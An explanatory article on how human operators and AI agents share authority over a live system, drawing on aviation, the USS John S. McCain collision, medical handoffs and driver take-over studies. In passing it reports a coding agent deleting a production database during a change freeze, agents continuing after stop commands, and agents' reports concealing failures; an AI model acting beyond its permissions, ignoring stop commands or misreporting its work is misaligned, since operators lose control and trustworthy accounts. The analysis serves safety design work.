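# Unclear Division of Authority Between Human Operators and AI Agents Working the Same Task

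## What does it mean for a person and an AI agent to share authority over one system?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in a live system over several steps and chooses the steps itself. Companies now give such agents access to software that people also operate, so a person and an agent may work on the same fault at the same time. If nobody has settled which of them may do what, and when, they can undo each other's changes, each leave a necessary step to the other, or together lose control of the system, even when each acts sensibly on the information it has. The problem is older than AI agents. Pilots, ships' officers and drivers of partly automated cars have all met it, and much of the theory comes from work on aircraft and industrial plants.

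In an invented case, an online shop is failing on the evening of a sale. Pages take twenty seconds to load, and a third of payments do not go through. An alarm wakes the on-call engineer, whose turn it is that week to deal with faults at any hour, and also starts an AI agent. Both can change the number of servers that run the shop, the routing of customers' requests to those servers, and the database that holds the orders. The shop is their shared process, the system they both act on.

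*From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a paper on agents in the automated pipelines that build, test and release software, describes almost exactly this situation. It argues that ambiguous authority between an agent and an on-call engineer can delay the repair or produce conflicting actions. The paper offers this as a reason for research and reports no measurements of these effects.

### Authority, permission, responsibility and ability

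Authority is the right to decide on and carry out a given action at a given time. Permission is what the software lets someone do, which may be more or less than their authority. Responsibility is the duty to deal with something beforehand and to answer for the result afterwards. Ability is having the skill, tools, information and time to act well.

Authority applies to specific actions, so whether the agent "has authority over the shop" is too broad a question. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, treats proposing, executing, approving, stopping and reassigning as separate powers that different parties may hold. The shop's agent might have authority to add servers on its own, authority only to propose a database restart, and no authority over routing.

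Any of the four can be present while others are missing. Suppose whoever installed the agent gave it an administrator's login because that was the quickest way to get it running. The agent then has permission to delete the order table but not the authority, because nobody gave it the right to do so. This mismatch can also arise without carelessness, when authority stated in words is translated into software permissions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, calls this translation the hardest security problem it faces. A policy may allow an agent to "read project logs", but the computer needs file paths, credentials and processes. Translating the policy too broadly gives the agent access nobody intended, and translating it too narrowly blocks useful work.

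A person can also have authority without permission. The company's rules may give the engineer the decision to switch to the standby database, while her login lacks the rights to do it and the colleague who could grant them is asleep. Or her login may work, but she joined three weeks ago and has never made the switch, so she lacks the ability. Lack of time has the same effect. A right to veto the agent's routing changes is of little use if each change takes four seconds and reading it takes her two minutes. The agent may be able to write a correct repair for a damaged order table without having either the authority or the login to run it.

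When a person and an agent share authority, responsibility is the part most easily separated from control. Suppose an agent makes a routing change while the engineer is still reading the alarm, and the shop loses orders. The next morning, she has to explain the loss. An approval button would not necessarily help. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts human approval as real only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may have to answer for outcomes she could not meaningfully control.

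Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, draw the rule from cases of this kind that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The rule is hard to follow because ability can change within minutes. If the outage also takes down the monitoring software, the agent loses most of its information about the shop, but its authority doesn't change.

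The word "authority" causes some confusion in this literature. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), which breaks control over high-risk automated systems into separate powers, attributes "command authority" to both a legitimate service and an attacker who has seized the same command path. In the sense used for the shop, the attacker has permission but no authority.

### Two controllers, and what each must know about the other

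The engineer and the agent are both controllers, meaning that each observes a process and acts to change it. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives four conditions for controlling a system. A controller needs a goal, actions that affect the system's state, feedback about that state, and a model of the system, which Leveson calls a process model. Even a thermostat meets all four. Its goal is a set temperature, its action is switching the heating on or off, its feedback comes from a sensor, and its model consists of the current reading, the setting and perhaps a rule or two about how rooms warm up.

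A process model, whether in software or in a person's head, must contain the same three kinds of information: how the system's variables depend on one another, what their current values are, and how the system can move from one state to another. For the shop, the model might include the facts that adding servers speeds up the pages until the servers' combined connections overwhelm the database, that sixty servers are running, and that restarting the database takes ninety seconds. Leveson traces many accidents to a process model that no longer matched the process. A controller with an outdated model may give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give a sound one too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long.

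With one controller, good feedback is enough to keep the model accurate. A second controller makes this harder, because the state of the system now depends on somebody else's actions too. At 21:04 the engineer suspects the database and restarts it. In the same minute the agent sends half of the customers to a second data centre. By 21:07 the pages load quickly. The engineer's feedback is correct, but her conclusion that the restart cured the fault may well be wrong, and when the agent later moves the customers back, the shop slows down again. Likewise, if the agent's inputs contain only the shop's measurements, they show only that the database disappeared at 21:04, and the agent may treat the deliberate restart as a new failure and try to repair it.

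Each controller's process model has to include what the other controller is doing, what it is about to do and what it takes its own job to be. Leveson's example is an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. During the approach, the pilot switched off his flight director, a system that shows steering cues, and assumed that the copilot would switch off his own, but the copilot did not. With one flight director still on, selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a descent mode in which the automatic throttle did not hold the airspeed, and this contributed to the crash. The pilot's wrong assumption about his colleague left him with a false picture of the aircraft. The accident involved two people sitting side by side, so it shows how this error works but not how often an engineer and an agent will misjudge each other. An engineer and an agent often have less to go on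 than two pilots do. They may have only a chat window and some logs, and the agent may finish a change before anyone has read about it.

In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) present a general diagram of collaborating controllers in which every controller, human or automated, has models of the controlled process, its collaborators, other controllers and the environment.

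### Peers, supervisors and taking turns

In a supervisory arrangement, the person sets the goal, watches and intervenes, while the machine acts. An autopilot is the standard example. In a peer arrangement, the person and the agent can each act directly on the shared process. The shop is a peer arrangement because the engineer and the agent can each change the server count without the other.

Aviation has far more experience with supervised machines, and with teams of people, than with machines as peers. Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions between controllers from the aerospace literature and found more complex forms of collaboration in systems not yet in service than in those already flying, though they note that the sample does not represent all systems. In software, a peer arrangement is easy to create, sometimes without anyone deciding on it, because the agent gets an account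 and a few tools while the engineer keeps her existing account.

A person and an AI agent may both have authority to act on a system without acting at the same time. In shared control they act simultaneously, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both apply force to the steering wheel. In traded control they take turns, as two pilots do when one announces that he is taking the aircraft and the other confirms it. A peer arrangement allows either, and without rules it can shift from one to the other unnoticed. The driver feels the lane-keeping system's force through the wheel, and the two forces combine into one movement. But a server count is a number that either the engineer or the agent can overwrite, and the engineer gets no such physical signal when the agent changes it.

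### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a useful vocabulary for these arrangements. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and it describes five levels by the user's role in each. A very capable agent can be at the lowest level if it must consult its user before every step. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the range of things an agent can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended has little agency but a good deal of autonomy.

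| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Runs the whole workflow | The agent drafts a command and the engineer decides whether to use it |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time | The agent adds servers while the engineer repairs the database |
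| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Sends messages, pauses it, requests changes | The agent runs the repair and asks which customers matter most |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or an action that needs sign-off | Approves, rejects, supplies credentials | The agent asks only before it restarts the database |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch | The engineer watches, or shuts the agent down |

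Only the collaborator role is designed to make the user and the agent peers. In the operator role, the agent acts on the user's command. In the consultant role and those above it, the agent does the work and the user influences it from outside. Feng and colleagues note that a user in the consultant role may have no way to take control directly.

That answer covers the channel between a user and her agent, but not who can make changes to the shop. An engineer whose official role is approver, or even observer, usually still has her own login. Once she uses it during an outage, she and the agent are acting as peers, whatever the product's documentation calls her. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever issues the initial request to the agent. In the shop, an alarm started the agent, on instructions that another team may have written months earlier. The engineer may therefore not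 be its user, in which case none of the five roles describes her.

A single level for a whole agent also hides differences between its actions. The shop's agent might treat the engineer as an observer when it adds servers and as an approver when it restarts the database. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of online services, grades each system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. This is a sensible measure of risk, but it is of little use to an engineer who needs to know about one particular action. For this reason, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has separate settings for whether an agent may take part in an action and how independently it may then proceed.

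*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this sort to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles, then adopts Feng and colleagues' five. The same label can mean different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues name the user's role, so their consultant is a person whom a largely independent agent asks for advice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, also reproduces a scale that names the AI's role, where "AI as a consultant" means a system that contributes only when a person calls on it. Two colleagues who agree to run the agent "at consultant level" could have nearly opposite arrangements in mind.

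### Four ways a division of authority fails

Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), extends an established hazard analysis method to teams and names four kinds of problems with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches.

A gap is a necessary action that each controller leaves to the other. In the shop, the standby database stops copying new orders, and nobody restarts it, because the engineer counts on the agent for routine checks and the agent's instructions reserve the database for the engineer. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a similar case at an iron and steel plant. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working, and it stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. The book also reports a suggestion that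 such failures become more likely as more layers of management separate the two groups from a common superior. An on-call engineer and an agent configured by a distant platform team may be in a similar position, though nobody has tested the idea on them.

An overlap is an action or variable that both controllers act on at once. For example, the engineer cuts the server count from sixty to forty to relieve the database while the agent raises it to ninety to speed up the pages. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of co-activity, although these were only a small percentage of all areas. We can't infer the rate for software from this figure, but it is a reason to look first at overlaps.

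A bad transfer is a failure during a handoff, when authority passes from one controller to the other. For example, the engineer types that she is taking over the database when the agent is halfway through moving the orders to a new table, and the agent stops at once, leaving half of the orders in each table. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should respond when a user asks to take over. They raise the question for the collaborator role, where takeovers are part of the design.

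A mismatch leaves a controller answerable for something that it lacks the authority, information or time to control. The engineer signs the report for the whole outage, including forty routing changes that the agent made before she opened her laptop. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on new kinds of aircraft, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) define a mismatch more broadly, as one party having the authority to perform an activity while a different party is responsible for its outcome. By that definition, a mismatch exists whenever a person supervises a machine or a manager delegates. It becomes dangerous because of the added work, since the responsible party has to monitor the one that acts. In the shop, the engineer has to do this while she is trying to repair the database.

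## How do people and agents lose track of which of them is in control?

An engineer watching an agent while she repairs a database needs to know what the agent will do next if she leaves it alone. That depends on its mode, a setting that changes what the same command or event will do. Suppose the shop's agent has three modes. In observe mode it only reads the shop's measurements, in propose it also drafts changes for the engineer to run, and in act it makes the changes itself. If she types "go ahead with the database restart" in propose mode, she gets a draft command. If she types it in act mode, the agent restarts the database, which takes it down for ninety seconds. Mode confusion occurs when a controller believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. Here it would leave the engineer mistaken about who is running the repair.

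### Modes that change by themselves

Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, where one key can do different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), and again in the article *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), that this research did not cover the automation in newer airliners. In their account, a mode error requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes. They argued that the newer aircraft also required "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

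The flight management system in the aircraft that Sarter and Woods studied can change mode on its own, for example when the plane reaches a preset altitude or when the software intervenes to keep the pilot out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot who misses the change can then go wrong by doing nothing, whereas a user who is wrong about the mode of a word processor does no damage until she types something. The pilot also has no action of his own to remind him that the mode changed.

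Pilots can easily miss such changes because of how they use their displays. An aircraft's behaviour changes slowly during most of a flight, so pilots do not watch the mode indications constantly. They work out when a change is due and look then. This works for changes they commanded or expect, but nothing prompts them to look for an unexpected one. The display may therefore show the new mode correctly while the pilot keeps flying as if the old one were still active.

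Sarter and Woods describe other features that add to the difficulty. Each display shows only part of the mode information. Instructions take longer to have a visible effect, so mistakes take longer to surface. Either pilot can change the settings without the other's consent, and the effect of one pilot's input may depend on what the other has already done. The demands also tend to peak when pilots are busiest, such as during the final approach.

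The crash at Bangalore, where one pilot wrongly assumed that the other had switched off his flight director, also involved a mode change that the pilot did not expect. The aircraft entered open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft holds its speed by descending steeply. Sarter and Woods list three ways to activate this mode. Two require the pilot to pull a knob, and the third is to select a lower altitude within 200 feet of the previously selected one. They infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within that range. He would then have expected the mode to stay the same and had little reason to check it. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

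Besides drawing on accidents, Sarter and Woods collected descriptions of automation surprises from experienced airline pilots, watched other pilots retrain from older cockpits to computerised ones, and had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission full of events that tested their understanding. During an aborted take-off, 65 percent of the twenty did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not switch it off. Only four handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them said he was following standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. When air traffic control told the pilots to break off an automatic approach to avoid a collision, most knew only one of the several ways to disengage the mode, and fourteen mistook at least one inappropriate way for a correct one. About half did not know how the automation would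 respond to losing the radio signal that guides the descent. Sarter and Woods designed the mission to probe weak points, so these figures show how patchy trained pilots' understanding was at difficult moments, but they do not measure how often such errors happen on ordinary flights.

Sarter and Woods also observed that several pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. They interpret this as pilots treating the automation like a human crew member, who would understand that naming a target meant flying to it. The mistake is probably easier to make with an agent that converses in ordinary language. If the engineer types "leave the database to me" and the agent replies "Understood", she has good reason to expect it to leave the database alone, as a colleague would. But the reply may have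 changed nothing in the software that determines whether the agent can restart the database. She may also know the agent's modes less well than the pilots knew theirs, because pilots train on a particular aircraft, while an on-call engineer may be working with an agent whose settings another team changed last week.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48. The crew believed they had lost steering, but steering control was available throughout, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation.

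The ship had a touch-screen control system, and sailors could steer from several stations, including the helm, the lee helm beside it and an emergency station near the stern. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering could move from one to the other. In backup manual mode, a station could take steering without anyone's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had lost faith in the automated functions after months of false alarms. He ordered backup mode at about 04:35 that morning because it gave him more direct control, but he did not know that it also let one station take steering without the other's agreement.

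At about 05:20 Sanchez saw that his new helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was having trouble handling steering and speed together. He told Bordeaux to keep the wheel and had the throttles moved to Dontrius Mitchell at the lee helm. The port throttle moved to the lee helm as intended, but at 05:20:39 steering moved there too. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine that quotes the NTSB's report, reports that the steering mode changed in the same second, from backup manual to computer-assisted manual.

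The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken steering by accident, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor all denied touching a control that could have done that.

Bordeaux turned his wheel, felt no response from the ship and called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do. Neither he nor Mitchell realised that Mitchell now had the steering. Both screens showed the name of the station in control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document. ProPublica found the box easy to overlook when it built a replica of the consoles for *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The two men were also in the same position as the pilot at Bangalore, because they expected control of the throttles to move and had no reason to check the steering.

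The helmsman had been holding the rudder between one and four degrees to the right to counter the current, The Diplomat (2017) reported. When the lee helm took over, the rudder moved to the centre and the current immediately began to push the ship left.

A large red button on the bridge would have returned steering to the helm, and the NTSB judged that pressing it at once would probably have prevented the collision. But the sailors believed that the button sent steering to the stern. The officer of the deck left it alone for a different reason, according to a summary of the NTSB's report by the accident-analysis consultant Paradies (2019), in *The Blame Root Cause*. She thought that the button only put the steering into manual mode, and that the steering was already in manual. The helm was in manual, but the lee helm had control and was in a different mode.

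A second setting that nobody had noticed made the turn sharper. Mitchell believed he had linked the two throttles, so when he was ordered to slow down, he thought he was slowing both propellers. Only the port propeller slowed, to 44 revolutions a minute, while the starboard one stayed at 87. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* reports that at 05:23 the emergency station in the stern took over steering with its own control set to 33 degrees left, and the rudder swung hard the wrong way. Steering then passed back and forth between the bridge and the stern for 26 seconds. The bridge crew regained it and turned right less than a minute before the ships collided.

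Mode confusion only partly explains the accident. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch screens made the operators' errors more likely, and that the written procedures left out the steps for transferring control between stations. The fourteen people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day.

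Everyone who gained or lost the steering on the McCain was human, so the accident offers no evidence about what an AI agent would do in Mitchell's place. But a person working with an agent could also lose control without knowing it, as Bordeaux did. His wheel stopped responding, which alerted him that something was wrong, even though he misjudged what. The engineer would not get that warning if the shop's agent started acting when she believed it had stopped, because her own commands would keep working normally.

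### Searching for mode confusion before it happens

The pilots and sailors discovered their mistakes when the machine did something odd. Designers can look for such mistakes earlier if they describe the operator as carefully as they do the machine. *Modes in human-automation interaction* (Degani and Kirlik, 1995) was an early attempt, using a field study of how pilots, controllers and technicians move between modes. In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby, and separately Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, published methods that use such descriptions to search systematically for mode confusion.

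The analyst writes the machine as a state machine, which lists the states it can be in and the events that move it from each state to another. The analyst writes the operator's mental model in the same form, starts both in the same state, and gives both the same events. If the machine and the mental model are in different modes after any event, the analyst has found a possible mode confusion and the sequence of events that would produce it. A program called a model checker can do this exhaustively by trying every possible event from every pair of states it reaches, until it finds no new pairs. Rushby used one to find a known problem in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner.

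The shop's agent, for example, has observe, propose and act modes, and the engineer can pause it while it is in act mode. The "resume" command returns it from the pause to act mode and has no effect if the agent is already acting. The pause also expires after 30 minutes, because whoever configured the agent didn't want a forgotten pause to leave the shop unattended all night. The engineer knows about the modes, the pause and the command, but not the time limit.

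| Event | Agent's actual mode | Mode in the engineer's model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | Observe | Observe |
| She selects propose | Propose | Propose |
| She selects act | Act | Act |
| She pauses the agent at 21:10 | Paused | Paused |
| Thirty minutes pass | Act | Paused |

The agent can be in any of four modes, and the engineer can believe it is in any of the four, which gives sixteen possible pairs. The search reaches five of them. In four, the engineer's belief matches the agent's actual mode. In the fifth, the agent is acting while the engineer believes it is paused.

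Suppose she paused the agent to repair the order table by hand. At 21:40 the agent returns to its earlier plan and starts moving orders out of the table she is editing. She does not check whether its mode has changed, because she believes only her own command can end the pause. If she finishes at 21:50 and selects "resume", the command has no effect, but she now correctly believes that the agent is acting. She may never learn that it had already been acting for ten minutes, and may attribute the missing orders to her own repair.

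The analyst can test a remedy by changing one of the two descriptions and repeating the search. Removing the timer eliminates the disagreement, but a forgotten pause then lasts until somebody notices. Telling the engineer about the timer is not enough, because unless she watches the clock, she will eventually not know whether the agent is paused or acting. A message at 21:40 would tell her, but she is busy and may miss it, since the pilots' experience suggests that people miss signals they are not looking for. It would be better for the software to ask her at 21:40 whether the agent may continue, and to keep it paused until somebody answers. The pause then ends only on a command, and the reminder removes most of the risk of a forgotten pause.

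Degani and Heymann's method checks whether the interface gives the operator enough information to do the task without ambiguity. If the engineer's screen shows "agent connected" both when the agent is paused and when it is acting, no amount of training will let her tell the two apart. Degani and Heymann apply the same test to manuals and training material.

The search is only as good as the two descriptions it compares. Rushby suggested drawing the mental model from human-factors experts, training material or simple requirements of consistency, but a tired engineer with her own idea of how the agent works may match none of these. The search also shows that a disagreement can happen, but not how often it will. Not every disagreement matters much. If the engineer believes the agent is proposing when it is only observing, she waits for a draft that doesn't come, which is a nuisance in most outages.

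The method also suits some parts of an AI agent better than others. It works for the software around the AI model, which switches modes by fixed rules, but is much less useful where the pause exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. Nothing then guarantees that the agent stays paused, so an accurate state machine has to allow a step from paused to acting at any moment, and the search finds the dangerous pair immediately, without any timer. People have been wrong about whether an agent had stopped. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes.

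### When the agent is wrong about the person

On the McCain, Mitchell had the steering without knowing it, so the confusion was on both sides. An AI agent can also be wrong about who is in control. An agent built on a language model works mostly from text, namely its standing instructions, the messages so far and what it has read from logs and other tools. Saying that it "believes" the engineer has taken over the database means only that it acts as though she has. That belief can go wrong in several ways, even if the agent follows its instructions perfectly.

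An agent may correctly check who is in control and still act on outdated information. For example, an agent reads at 21:10 that nobody is working on the database, then spends four minutes examining logs and planning a repair. An engineer takes over at 21:12, and the agent restarts the database at 21:14. The longer an agent works between checking and acting, the more likely this error becomes.

The agent may also lose information that it once had. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. In a long session, the software that runs the agent may replace older messages with a summary to make room. At 21:12 the engineer wrote "I have the database, don't touch it until I say so." An hour later the summary reads "engineer investigating database problems". This is true but leaves out the prohibition, and the agent's standing instructions still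 permit it to restart a slow database.

The information may also never have reached the agent. The engineer may announce on a conference call that she is taking the database, while the agent reads only the incident ticket. Or she may log in and start work without telling anyone, as people do when a shop is losing money. The agent then sees only the effects of her work and may again mistake a deliberate shutdown for a failure.

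The search for mode confusion can also be used to find cases where the agent is wrong about who is in control. Here it compares who actually holds the database, the engineer or the agent, with who the agent believes holds it. There are four combinations, and the events above can produce all of them. If the engineer takes over through the ticket, the actual holder and the agent's belief both change and still agree. If she takes over by telephone, or if the summary drops her message, she holds the database while the agent believes that it does, and both may act on it at once. If she takes over through the ticket and hands back by telephone, the agent holds the database but believes that she does, so it leaves a necessary repair undone. This error is easy to overlook because it produces no strange action.

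It is hard to establish from public records how often agents make these errors. Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents from two public repositories and sorted them into twelve kinds of failure between people and agents. They found that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between the points where the person is involved. The organisation deploying the agent decides how much that is, so the same model can fail differently in different settings. They also connect the failures that went unnoticed to aviation research on mode error, but note that this research studied trained operators of automation with fixed functions. Incident reports seldom document consistently whether an agent needed approval or ran in the background, so Wang and colleagues could grade autonomy only as low or high. The safety benchmarks they reviewed fix the user's role in advance,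 so they do not cover an engineer who takes over halfway through.

To show that an agent was wrong about who had control, an investigator would need the text the agent was working from when it acted, and the time and channel of the takeover. An experiment could supply all of this. Sarter and Woods put planned events into a simulated flight and questioned the pilots afterwards. A researcher could likewise have a person take over part of a test system at a chosen moment, sometimes through the ticket and sometimes through a direct login, and record whether the agent's next action respected the takeover.

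Designers can prevent much of this without waiting for such results. The software can keep one record of who controls the database and check it immediately before each change the agent makes. A shortened context then does no harm, because the check doesn't depend on the agent's memory. The record could still change between the check and the agent's change, but a lock can prevent that. The takeover by telephone is harder to handle, because the record is correct only if somebody updates it. An engineer in the middle of an outage will probably skip a separate form, so her first command on the database should update the record automatically.

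## Why does work get dropped when control passes between a person and an agent?

A record of who controls the database can be correct while nobody is working on it. Suppose the shop's agent has spent three hours moving orders to a new table. At 23:40 it reaches its spending limit, assigns the ticket to the on-call engineer and stops. The record now names her, but she is asleep. The move is two-thirds done, and the standby database is receiving no new orders because the agent turned off copying at the start and would have turned it back on at the end.

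A handoff caused this gap. The agent followed its instructions, and the engineer did nothing wrong by sleeping when no alarm had gone off.

### Five steps

A complete handoff has five steps. The holder offers the task and says exactly what it is offering. It then describes what is finished, what is under way and what could go wrong. The receiver accepts. The holder confirms that it has heard the acceptance. Finally, the holder releases the task by stopping work on it and giving up the right to act on it.

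| Missing step | Result | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Nobody holds the task, or both do | The agent crashes and the ticket still names it; or the engineer starts editing the table without telling the agent |
| Transfer of state | The receiver holds the task without knowing its state | She accepts "the order move" and doesn't learn that copying to the standby is off |
| Acceptance | Nobody holds the task | The agent assigns the ticket to a sleeping engineer and stops |
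| Confirmation | Both may hold the task | She writes "I've got it" in a chat channel that the agent doesn't read, and it carries on |
| Release | Both hold the task | The agent acknowledges her, but a script that it started an hour ago keeps running |

The order of the steps also matters. If the holder releases a task before the other side accepts it, the task may be left with no one working on it. If the holder keeps working until it receives an acceptance, both sides may end up working on the task, because the acceptance can get lost. Adding confirmations doesn't remove this choice, because any of them can get lost too. This is the two generals' problem, and computer scientists have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable channel can make both sides certain that they agree.

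So the designer has to decide for each task whether a gap in control or an overlap would do less harm. Two controllers writing to the order table at once can corrupt it, so the agent should stop writing when it offers to hand over control, but keep watching the table and raising the alarm until somebody accepts. During a sale, ten minutes without adjusting the server count may do more harm than a brief overlap, so the agent should keep adjusting it until the engineer takes over.

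A message is also not enough to release control. The agent may have scheduled jobs or started scripts that keep running after its last reply, and in real incidents agents have kept working after people typed stop commands. The release is complete when those processes have ended or the agent no longer has permission to make changes. A release can also be too abrupt, so an agent that is partway through moving orders should first finish the current batch or undo it.

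### Pilots and incident commanders

Flight instructors teach pilots to hand over control with a three-part spoken exchange. The pilot who is flying offers the controls, the other says he has them, and the first confirms it. The exchange takes a few seconds, and the first pilot keeps flying until he hears the reply. The pilots need to say little about the state of the flight because they have been sitting in front of the same instruments since take-off. The normal steering mode on the USS John S. McCain gave similar protection by requiring a button press at both stations.

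Google's published guidance on site reliability engineering, its name for the work of keeping large online services running, covers a handoff in which the receiver knows much less. During a serious outage, one person, the incident commander, directs the response and keeps track of who is doing what. Before leaving, the commander brings the successor up to date by phone or video call, states outright that the successor is now in charge, and stays on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges it. The others working on the outage are also told. Telling them would matter in the shop, since a colleague who missed the handoff may keep sending questions and warnings to the previous holder.

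Both procedures assume that a competent person who says "I have it" will then act accordingly. An agent's "Understood" gives no such assurance, so its acceptance of a task has to change a setting or record that the software checks. Some agent protocols now record handoffs this way. An agent handing off a task needs an equivalent of staying on the call. If the engineer doesn't answer, the agent should treat the silence as a refusal and ring again or try somebody else.

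### I-PASS in nine hospitals

The best measurements of handoffs come from medicine, where residents (doctors in training) pass their patients to a colleague at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a standard handoff procedure called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats back the essentials. The hospitals also ran a workshop and a role-playing session, had senior doctors observe handoffs and give feedback, and added the I-PASS headings to the written handoff document.

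Each hospital counted errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched the wards' records for possible errors, and two doctors then classified each one without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Unpreventable harm barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8, which is some evidence that the hospitals had not simply become less thorough in recording. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 afterwards, so the improvement required almost no extra time.

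The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though chance could account for that. Handoffs improved at all nine, so better handoffs did not guarantee fewer errors. Medication errors, the largest category, stayed about the same. The hospitals introduced the list of headings, the training and the repeating back together, so nobody can say which contributed most to the drop.

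Later work on surgical patients found a similar split. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) assessed 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the programme began, the notes were better on eight of nine points, but readmissions showed no statistically significant change. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

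The I-PASS headings give an agent a good template for the second step, the transfer of state. In the note at 23:40, the agent would begin with severity, explaining that the situation is urgent because new orders have no standby copy. It would then summarise the move and list what remains, with copying at the top. Under contingency plans, it would warn the engineer not to rerun the moving script from the beginning, since that would duplicate orders. She would then write back what she intends to do first, so that a mistake in her understanding would show at once.

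The residents had an advantage because a doctor knows from training what another doctor needs to hear. An agent's note contains whatever the language model picks out of several hours of text. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also point to research in which agents' reports concealed failures. It would be safer if ordinary software filled in the facts from the logs, such as which commands ran and which jobs are switched off, and the agent added only the explanation.

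### How quickly drivers take over

Residents change shift at a known hour, when both doctors expect the handoff, but an agent may return control at any moment. The closest experiments to that are on drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from the car's request, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

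Comparisons within individual studies show what affects how quickly drivers take over. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while looking at a screen that the driver did not have to hold added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a request made by sound or vibration than to one that was only visual.

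Drivers who had more time to take over took about 1.35 seconds longer to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare check the mirrors and settle into a driving position first. They conclude that a short take-over time should not necessarily be a design target. A quick reaction may be a bad sign, because several studies found abrupt braking or steering when drivers had little time.

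The meta-analysis measured how long drivers took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards. Only five of the studies used a real car. The averages are too low because they leave out drivers who never reacted. Accidents are more likely to come from the rare driver who takes far longer than average, and Zhang and colleagues decline to say how many seconds of warning would be safe.

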